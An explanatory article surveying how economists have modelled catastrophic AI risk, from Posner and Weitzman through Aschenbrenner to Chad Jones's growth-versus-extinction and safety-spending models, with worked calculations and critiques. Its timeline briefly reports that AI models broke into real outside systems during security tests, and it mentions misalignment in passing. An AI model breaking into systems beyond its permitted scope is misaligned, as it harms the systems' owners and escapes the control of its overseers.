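# How economists' views of catastrophic AI risk have changed since 2022

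## What did economists say about AI catastrophe before ChatGPT?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence, through misuse or its own behaviour, causes deaths or loss of control on a vast scale, up to human extinction. Economists who study it ask how much income or growth a society should give up to lower that chance. The field is small and young. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists had methods for putting a price on disasters and models in which AI pushes growth far above its historical rate, but very few had combined the two. Most economists who published concerns about AI wrote about jobs, inequality and the power of large firms.

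### Basic terms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. An asteroid that kills everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a war that returns the survivors to the Stone Age for good. A pandemic that kills one person in ten would not be one, because humanity could recover.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that raised growth from 2% a year, the American average over the past 150 years, to 10% would qualify, because incomes would double every seven years instead of every 35. Transformative AI need not be dangerous. It also need not be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all mental work.

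The value of a statistical life is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 for a device that lowers their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policy uses a figure of about that size. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates that for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. These figures are based on how people trade money against small, private risks, and it is an open question whether they apply to a risk that would kill everybody at once.

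Curvature of utility, also called relative risk aversion, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction approaches an upper limit. An economist who assumes 2 will therefore give up much less, and accept much less risk, for a richer future than one who assumes 1.

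### Catastrophe without AI

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Edward Parson's *The Big One* (2007) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Posner's main method was to divide yearly spending on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened. This gave the probability at which the spending would make sense, which he then compared with scientists' estimates.

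Posner estimated that a ten-kilometre asteroid would kill 6 billion people, doubled that to account for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Dividing annual spending on the asteroid threat, about $4 million, by that loss implied a yearly probability on the order of 1 in 100 million, close to the real estimates. For a two-kilometre asteroid, he assumed 1.5 billion deaths and valued each life at $2 million. The implied probability was then about a thousand times lower than the estimated 1 in 250,000, which meant that humanity was spending too little.

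The jump from $50,000 to $2 million came from Posner's own rule of cutting the value of life a hundredfold for any probability below one in a million. Parson found none of the reasons for this rule persuasive. He also pointed out that the method ignores whether spending would reduce the risk, and that if no available measure can, the right amount to spend is zero. Both problems also apply to AI, where the probability, the value of what is at stake and the effect of safety spending are all in dispute. Posner did consider super-intelligent machines that attack or enslave people, but he set them aside because decades of scientific advance would have to come first, which left open what to do after those decades.

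The most ambitious theory came from work on climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2008) started from the fact that people learn about risks from a limited number of observations. If outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width, accounting for that uncertainty gives a distribution with fat tails, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as the outcomes get worse. The value of one more unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. For severe enough disasters, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount that society should pay today to secure a unit of future consumption grows without limit. Weitzman called this the Dismal Theorem.

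To get a usable number, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and tied it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. With a utility curvature of 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if the value of life is 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. A serious analysis would then have to include futures in which people lose 99% of their consumption, which no climate model of the time did, and its answer would depend on a parameter that nobody knows how to measure. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the standard models of climate policy, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk.

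Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes other than climate change included "runaway computer systems", pandemics, nanotechnology and nuclear proliferation. He considered climate change the most worrying, though he admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition", and he gave reasons for only two of the comparisons. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. Neither reason applies to a machine more capable than its makers, so by his own standard AI arguably belongs closer to climate change than to asteroids, though he did not discuss this.

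Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, then showed that a society facing several catastrophes cannot judge them one at a time, because averting them all may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. Part of the intuition is that each programme uses up a share of consumption, and giving up a further share hurts a poorer society more. Their abstract lists nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, mega-viruses, climate change and "others", without mentioning AI.

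### Growth without catastrophe

A different group of economists asked how fast AI could make the economy grow. They started from a theory in which researchers produce new ideas and those ideas raise incomes. In a standard version, the flow of new ideas equals S^λ × A^φ, where S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and λ and φ measure how much each contributes. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and growth in the number of researchers limits long-run economic growth.

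Machines that do research would remove that limit. More ideas raise output, output pays for more machine researchers, and these find more ideas. If S grows in proportion to A, the flow of ideas becomes proportional to A^(λ+φ), and when λ + φ exceeds 1, growth speeds up without bound. Economists use the term "growth explosion" for growth far above the historical 2% a year, possibly accelerating forever.

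Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main qualification in 2019. According to Keyun Ruan's survey of the field in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they found that AI's effect on growth depends on how easily machines substitute for people, how ideas come about, and bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are essential tasks that are hard to improve, so they limit the gain from improving everything else. For example, AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still wait years for the trials. In a 2021 article, Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", the point at which growth accelerates sharply, and his results suggested that it was not near. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed the models in 2020 and worked out under what conditions automation would change the growth rate and workers' share of income.

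These papers dealt with output and wages and hardly considered whether AI might end the economy altogether. The citations in Jones's 2023 paper give a rough idea of how separate the two subjects were. The earlier work it cites on AI and explosive growth is by economists and people working with their models. For earlier warnings about AI and extinction, it cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Posner. No name appears in both groups. The literature on extinction was also small. Bostrom (2009) counted three serious books and one major paper on existential risk from the preceding years, by a philosopher, an astronomer, a judge and himself.

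### The main exception

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), written at Columbia University, added the risk of extinction to a model of economic growth. It built on a 2016 paper in which Jones argued that, as people get richer, it may be best to slow growth or steer research towards saving lives. Jones had modelled the deaths of individuals, but Aschenbrenner modelled a hazard that could end civilisation and listed "dangerous AI" among its sources, along with nuclear war and climate change.

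In his model the yearly hazard is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is total consumption, H is total output of safety goods, and the exponents determine how strongly each affects the hazard. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). Suppose the share of effort going to safety stays fixed. If β is larger than ε, growth still lowers the hazard. If the two are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level, and even a small constant hazard eventually leads to extinction. If ε is larger, growth raises the hazard, which also ends in extinction.

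But the share need not stay fixed. When curvature exceeds 1, the value of life rises faster than income. Using Jones's calibration for a curvature of 2, a year of life worth six years of consumption today would be worth thirteen after incomes doubled. A richer society therefore moves workers and scientists into safety. If ε exceeds β only moderately, the hazard rises and then falls, and humanity passes through what Aschenbrenner, following Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, calls a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the danger at first but shortens the dangerous period, which improves the odds of long-run survival. This holds even if people heavily discount future benefits. But if ε exceeds β by a lot and research yields quickly diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

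The model has two limitations when applied to AI. First, it assumes that a single decision-maker allocates all workers and scientists, whereas in practice a company that builds a dangerous system bears only a small part of the loss it might cause. Second, it treats AI only as one more hazard that grows with consumption. AI never speeds up research, so the model includes the danger of transformative AI but not the growth that would make people want it. Jones's models, which came after ChatGPT, weigh that growth against the danger.

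The blog Marginal Revolution, which the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen runs with Alex Tabarrok, reproduced the abstract of Aschenbrenner's paper in *Existential risk and growth* (2019), the month of the first draft. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued the working paper, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), and a revision with Trammell followed. There are few other examples of economists writing about AI catastrophe before ChatGPT. One is a paper that Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher published in July 2022, four months before its release, which treated AI as a possible catastrophe alongside pandemics and super-volcanoes.

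### What economists meant by the harms of AI

When economists wrote about harm from AI, they usually meant harm that was already happening or expected soon. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 how machines that replace workers could change wages, unemployment and inequality. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the local job losses that industrial robots had caused in the United States.

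Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave the broadest account of AI's potential harms in *Harms of AI* (2021). He worried that firms with enough data could weaken competition and manipulate their customers, that employers would automate too much and push down wages, and that AI would damage political debate. He acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial, but argued for understanding them before they became hard to reverse. He attributed them to the way companies and governments were using AI against workers and citizens, and thought regulation would have to redirect research because competition alone might not.

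Daron Acemoglu's *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the *Washington Post* in July 2021, opens with warnings about superintelligence from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. It then turns to the effects of existing systems on jobs, justice and democracy, and ends by urging readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm is no evidence against future harm, just as the hurricanes climate change causes now are no evidence that it cannot cause famines later. He added that misuse of a tool is a different problem from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended.

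Alexander was right about the logic, since Acemoglu's article gives no reason to think superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Acemoglu's advice makes more sense as a claim that talk of future AI distracts from regulating existing AI. That claim needs evidence too, and Alexander cited the Asilomar conference, where researchers from both camps had agreed on a joint agenda, as a counterexample.

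### Events since 2022

These are the events that economists' later arguments refer to.

- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023.** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model. An open letter the same month calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
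- **September 2024.** OpenAI previews o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.
- **December 2024 and April 2025.** OpenAI previews and then releases o3, the successor to o1.
- **2026.** AI companies disclose that their models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and calls for a slowdown return.

### Four kinds of movement

A report that some economist now "takes AI risk seriously" can mean any of four things.

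Economists can study the risk by including it in a model or a research programme without having an opinion about how large it is. Jones's 2023 paper, for example, uses a 1% or 2% yearly chance of extinction, and he calls both values "completely made up".

People in the field often use p(doom) to mean their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An economist can raise this estimate twentyfold, from one in a thousand to one in fifty, and still expect things to go well. Many economists never give a number. Bostrom noted that Posner, for example, rated existential risk only as "significant".

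Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% could both have signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Others who shared their views may not have signed because they disliked the other signatories or distrusted the proposed remedy.

Support for an AI policy doesn't necessarily show how seriously someone takes catastrophic risk. Acemoglu called for government oversight of AI in a 2021 article, as MIT News reported, but told readers to forget about superintelligence. Conversely, someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's model can think the danger is grave and still oppose a slowdown, because stagnation would keep humanity in the time of perils for longer.

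## Why did Chad Jones put human extinction into a growth model?

Chad Jones had worked on both halves of the problem before he combined them in *The A.I. Dilemma*. His 2016 paper was about technologies that might kill people, and his 2019 paper with Aghion and Benjamin Jones was about machines that produce ideas. In 2007, he and Robert Hall had also explained that people spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer because extra goods lose their appeal faster than extra years of life do. Most of the results in *The A.I. Dilemma* depend on that idea.

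### What drew him to the question

Jones presented the work on 26 May 2023 in a Princeton webinar series hosted by the economist Markus Brunnermeier. This was about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and a few days before Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The event page, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones on The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), describes a technology that could bring incredible economic gains and also threaten humanity's existence. According to the longer notes from Markus' Academy, Jones treated AI differently from nuclear technology because, although both might wipe people out, AI might also push growth above 2% a year, which electricity, semiconductors and the internet never did.

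The paper's opening pages refer to the same period. Jones cites early experiments with GPT-4 as a sign that generative models had exceeded expectations, mentions warnings from leading researchers at OpenAI and Google, and asks whether society should pause or stop AI research. He does not cite the open letter of March 2023.

Jones seems to have been driven more by curiosity than alarm. Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that he did some rough calculations out of curiosity and found the results surprising. He had been watching AI executives who expected their technology to be more important than electricity and possibly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of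 Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton as people who took the danger very seriously, and added, "I think if they do, we should too." OpenAI's o1 changed his sense of how fast AI was moving, but he did not encounter it until late 2024.

He also thought that an AI's ability to speed up science and its ability to end the world probably increase together, so an AI that could make everyone fifty times richer might well be strong enough to kill them. So he asked how much danger a society should accept to get the benefits.

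Jones circulated a conference draft in September 2023 and a working paper in November. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The results below come from the November working paper.

### When to switch the AI off

Jones starts by imagining a planner who cares equally about everyone and controls a single AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, for example 10% a year, but each year there is also a chance δ, for example 1%, that everybody dies. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off. If humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

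After T years consumption is c = c₀ × e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the yearly satisfaction that a person gets from consuming c, N is the number of people and ρ the discount rate, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × u(c) × N ÷ ρ.

Now suppose that the planner lets the AI run slightly longer. The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, so δ × u(c) per person. The gain is that consumption rises by the fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal:

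δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives

δ × v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c). The planner therefore stops when the yearly risk δ multiplied by v(c) equals the growth rate g, which happens when v(c) has risen to g ÷ δ. Jones calls g ÷ δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio.

N and ρ have dropped out, so neither the number of people nor how much the planner cares about the future makes a difference. This is partly because Jones assumes in this version that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the planner never has to compare a danger now with a benefit later.

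Americans today value a year of life at $250,000, or about six years of consumption, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g ÷ δ is 10, so the AI should run until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility.

### A one-in-three chance of extinction

At a curvature of 1, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Jones sets the satisfaction of being dead at zero and adds a constant so that the model gives life today the right value. If c is consumption as a multiple of the present American level, u(c) and v(c) both equal 6 + log c.

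To bring v from 6 to 10, log c has to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption, since e⁴ is about 55. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the chance of extinction is 33%. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

The planner compares welfare with and without AI. Without AI, welfare on this scale is 6. With 40 years of AI, there is a 67% chance of 10, so average welfare is higher, at 6.7.

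At a curvature of 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1 ÷ c, which can never exceed 7, however rich people get. Americans are already at 6. The same 40-year run would lift them to 6.98 with a probability of 67%, which is worth only 4.7, so the gamble that is attractive at a curvature of 1 is a bad one here. The planner switches the AI off when the value of life, now 7c − 1, reaches 10. This happens after four and a half years, when c is 1.57. At a curvature of 3, satisfaction cannot exceed 6.5 and the run is shorter still.

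These are the results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

| Curvature | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, every row falls to zero. The ratio g ÷ δ is then 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never turns the AI on. With 10% growth, the cutoff is a yearly risk of 1.67%, whatever the curvature. No estimate of AI risk is nearly precise enough to show whether the true risk is above or below that.

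At a curvature of 1, Jones's formula also implies, oddly, that the planner accepts a larger total risk when the AI is safer. Jones does not discuss this. If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, consumption rises more than a million-fold, and the chance that humanity dies along the way is 50%. At a curvature of 2, the planner runs the same AI for 11 years, with a total risk of about 5%. It is hard to believe that anyone's preferences have a curvature of 1. In the San Francisco talk, Jones said he had learned from the result that "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

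I think it is right to reject a curvature of 1 because its conclusion is repugnant. But anyone who does this is using their intuition about extinction to choose the curvature, so they can't use the model to check that intuition. Evidence from outside the model would help. The blog post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* puts the measured value at around 1.5.

At a curvature of 1.5, Jones's formula implies running AI for about eight years, with a total extinction risk of about 8%. This is closer to the low-risk rows of the table than to the high-risk row.

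### Who would take the gamble

The value of life rises with income, so rich and poor people should disagree about AI. Jones told Gilson that an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. If utility has a curvature of 2 and AI carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American would refuse to start the AI. A society with half the American level of consumption values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption, so it would run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

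The formula implies that someone who consumes a thousand times the American average should value a year of life at about 7,000 years of that consumption and refuse any AI with a yearly risk above roughly 1 in 70,000. Yet very rich people are building the technology. Jones's explanation is that entrepreneurs may tolerate far more risk than the average person. In San Francisco he added that the founder who succeeds without killing everyone would become the most famous person in history, a motive his model leaves out.

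### Infinite wealth

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently or do without it, and adoption carries a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile, rather than guessing a yearly risk as he had before. He later named this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicists who calculated, before the first atomic test, how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere.

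At a curvature of 2, welfare per person alive today comes to

7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g),

where r is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what welfare would be if people were infinitely rich from the start. The second is what they lose because they are not. Jones assumes that without AI r is 2% and growth is 2%, which gives 350 − 25 = 325. AI that raises growth to 10% cuts the loss from 25 to about 8, and welfare rises to 341.7. The planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%.

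If the AI causes a singularity, which in this model means immediate infinite consumption, welfare reaches its maximum of 350. The acceptable risk rises only to 7.1%, because 10% growth already provides most of the welfare that wealth can provide. When the curvature of utility is 3, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption is 2.6%.

The conclusion reverses if satisfaction has no ceiling. At a curvature of 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite satisfaction, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes a curvature above 1.

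### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This lowers r in the formula from 2% to 1.5%. With 10% growth and a curvature of 2, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Nearly all of this comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%. Extra consumption loses its value as people approach the ceiling, but extra years of life keep theirs. Jones describes those years as "in the same units" as extinction, since someone who wants to stay alive should not care whether they die from cancer or AI.

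At a discount rate of 2%, an endless stream of future years counts as 50 years today, and at 1.5% it counts as 67. Someone who cares only about length of life would accept up to a 25% chance of death to get from 50 to 67, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. The cutoffs approach that 25% as curvature rises and money matters less.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
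|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones has since quoted lower acceptable risks for AI that brings only growth. In San Francisco he gave 2% for a curvature of 2 and 0.5% for a curvature of 3, presumably from a different calibration. The figure for AI that also halves mortality stayed at about 25%. He told the audience that he had thought of himself as "a half a percent person" until his own preferences implied he should accept 25%.

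Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI only increases consumption, but raises it if AI also saves lives. Jones lowers the discount rate until r is 0.55% without AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, r drops to 0.05%, and the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

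The 91% figure deserves suspicion because Jones holds the birth rate constant as a share of the population. Fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future counts all those extra people. Jones saw the problem and offered a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, and the planner accepts a 50% risk. The direction of the result stays the same, but a good part of the 91% comes from the extra people. Jones also became more careful in his wording. In his September draft, he wrote that a low discount rate could justify any risk short of "sure disaster", but in November he wrote only of large risks.

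How the model treats population matters about as much as curvature. *modifying jones ai dilemma model* lets the birth rate change as well, which makes sense for a technology that doubles the human lifespan. When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%. If the planner values each additional person less as the population grows, the acceptable risk falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how fast that value declines.

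### The limits of the model

Neither of Jones's models estimates the probability of extinction. In the simple model he made it up, as he admits, and in the richer one he leaves the reader to compare the cutoff with an estimate from elsewhere. Slides from August 2025 for his later work on safety spending, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), cite a survey of experts with a median of 5%. This is almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth at a curvature of 2, well above the cutoff at 3, and far below every cutoff that includes longer lives. For someone who accepts the 5%, the decision therefore depends on whether AI would also lengthen lives through better medicine.

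But the medical argument depends on the alternative. Jones compares a dangerous AI that halves the death rate with a world with neither AI nor that progress. If narrower systems built only for medical research could deliver much of the benefit with much less danger, the planner should choose those, and a 29% cutoff would be irrelevant. Jones raises this option as a question in his 2025 slides.

Another alternative is to wait. Jones notes that safety research might lower the risk, in which case it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced further. By his own numbers, the loss from delay appears small. At a curvature of 2, if AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, each year of delay is about as bad for the planner as 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk. Waiting a year would therefore be worthwhile if safety work in that year reduced the risk by more than that.

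Tom Houlden's post extending the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), exposes a weakness in the stopping rule. Jones's simple economy grows only while the AI is on, so the planner has to choose between dangerous growth and none. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk and a curvature just above 1, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At curvatures of 2 and 3, the planner never switches it on. Running the AI is less attractive because it now adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth that people could have had safely.

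Jones assumes that everyone gets the same consumption and that the off switch works. A bigger simplification, which Aschenbrenner also makes, is that a single planner decides for everyone. In reality several companies decide, and Jones described their situation in San Francisco as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each founder might prefer that all of them slow down, but each expects the others to keep going, so they all race. Each company would also run the AI for longer than the planner would, because it bears so little of the loss. The planner's cutoff would therefore not predict what companies do, even if it were calculated perfectly.

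The planner also sees no difference between a disaster that certainly kills 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones concedes that many people would find the second much worse, and that accounting for this would lower his cutoffs. The equivalence holds partly because births in the model are a fixed percentage of the population, so the survivors of a disaster never make up for the people lost. Real populations do recover from plagues and wars, but they can't recover from extinction.

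Jones's planner takes the risk once, but AI companies release new models every few months. A society that accepted a 29% risk with each new model would have an 18% chance of surviving five of them, and would almost certainly destroy itself eventually. The planner would accept less risk each time, because each further gain in lifespan is worth less. Halving the death rate a second time, to 0.25%, would justify a risk of only about 17%.

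Jones has since given a reason to doubt the assumption that growth and danger arrive together. In June 2026 he told a Stanford podcast, as McDowell (2026) reports, that he was "more nervous than the average economist" about catastrophe and probably more worried than a year earlier. He compared the economy to a chain. To speed up growth, AI has to strengthen almost every link, which may take decades, but an attacker who uses AI to bring down the electricity grid has to break only one. If he is right, the early years of powerful AI would bring most of the danger and little of the growth. With growth still at 2% and a yearly risk of 1%, g ÷ δ would be 2, far below the 6 at which the planner in his simple model would switch the AI on.

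## How much would it be worth spending to reduce the risk?

The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* can run an AI or switch it off, but cannot make it safer. In early 2025, Jones let the planner spend money on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he assumes that companies will build powerful AI and asks what share of national income should go towards lowering the chance that it kills everyone. Jones writes that the question first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics, and that Covid-19 suggested a way to approach it.

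### The Covid comparison

Covid killed about 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts the risk of death at roughly 0.3%. To avoid it, people stayed at home and cut their spending, which reduced US GDP by nearly 4%. Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If a country gives up 4% of its income to reduce a 0.3% risk, it might reasonably spend a similar amount on a risk that could be much larger.

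Nobody had calculated that 4% was the right amount, but Jones thinks it was, if anything, too little. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Calculations using the value of a statistical life give a similar answer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. That is the value of protecting all of a person's remaining years, so a society could spread the spending over time. If the danger lies up to 20 years away, this comes to 5% or 6% of GDP a year. However, these figures are for eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones needed to model how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

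### The spending formula

Suppose a person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, they get the rest of their lives, worth V, which the discount factor β marks down because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c = y − x.

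Another dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought. It gains −δ′(x) × β × V, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. Spending is at its best level when the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by c × u′(c). The left side becomes x ÷ c, which equals s ÷ (1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right side splits into three factors:

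s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [β × V ÷ (c × u′(c))].

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones fills in deliberately low numbers. He supposes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of itself, so η is 0.01. He takes a risk of 1%. A life worth $10 million, divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is

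0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Because s is so small, s and s ÷ (1 − s) are nearly equal, so the answer is about 1.8% of GDP. In the paper, Jones puts a question mark after each of the first two numbers. Of the three, only the value of life has been measured for decades.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The short formula doesn't account for how η and the risk both change as spending grows. For the full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without safety work, that money can remove at most half of it, and that the danger arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as he says in his workshop slides.

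Even with such expensive safety, the model gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
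| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The amount worth spending is lower if safety work is less effective than in the baseline, because the money reduces the risk too little. It is also lower if safety work is more effective, because society needs less of it.

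In the baseline, future generations have no value, and people pay only to save their own lives. When Jones includes one future generation, equal in size to the present one, and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best share to spend nearly doubles. He leaves future generations out of the baseline because the case for spending is much harder to reject without them. Many earlier arguments for reducing existential risk relied on longtermism, the view that the enormous number of people who could live in the future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument also implies that the present generation should reduce the risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices, a principle no democratic government could adopt. They too conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending.

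### Cases where the answer is zero

Because his inputs were uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, which is why he claims that spending at least 1% is usually worthwhile.

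In 33.1% of the runs the best amount was zero, because even the first dollar of safety spending would be expected to save less than a dollar's worth of lives. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to produce this result, and so is making safety work only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Almost two-thirds of the runs give 1% or more, so hardly any fall between zero and 1%. Raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% increases the average best amount to 20.7% and reduces the share of zeros to 12.8%.

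The averages depend on the ranges, which Jones chose without data. The 8.1% figure is the average of the best budgets for each case, but a society has to pick one budget before it knows which case it is in, and the best single budget can differ from that average.

The annual shares are also inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, a person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, which adds up to about $88,000 even if income means only the $56,000 a year that the average American consumes. In return, the person's risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

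The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version. The model treats the ten years as a single period, so x is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is 180 single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, it should be 18. In Jones's solution the value of life and the risk appear only as a product, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, a 1% risk gives the result Jones reports for 0.1%, which is zero, and a 5% risk gives the result he reports for 0.5%, which is 8.3% of GDP.

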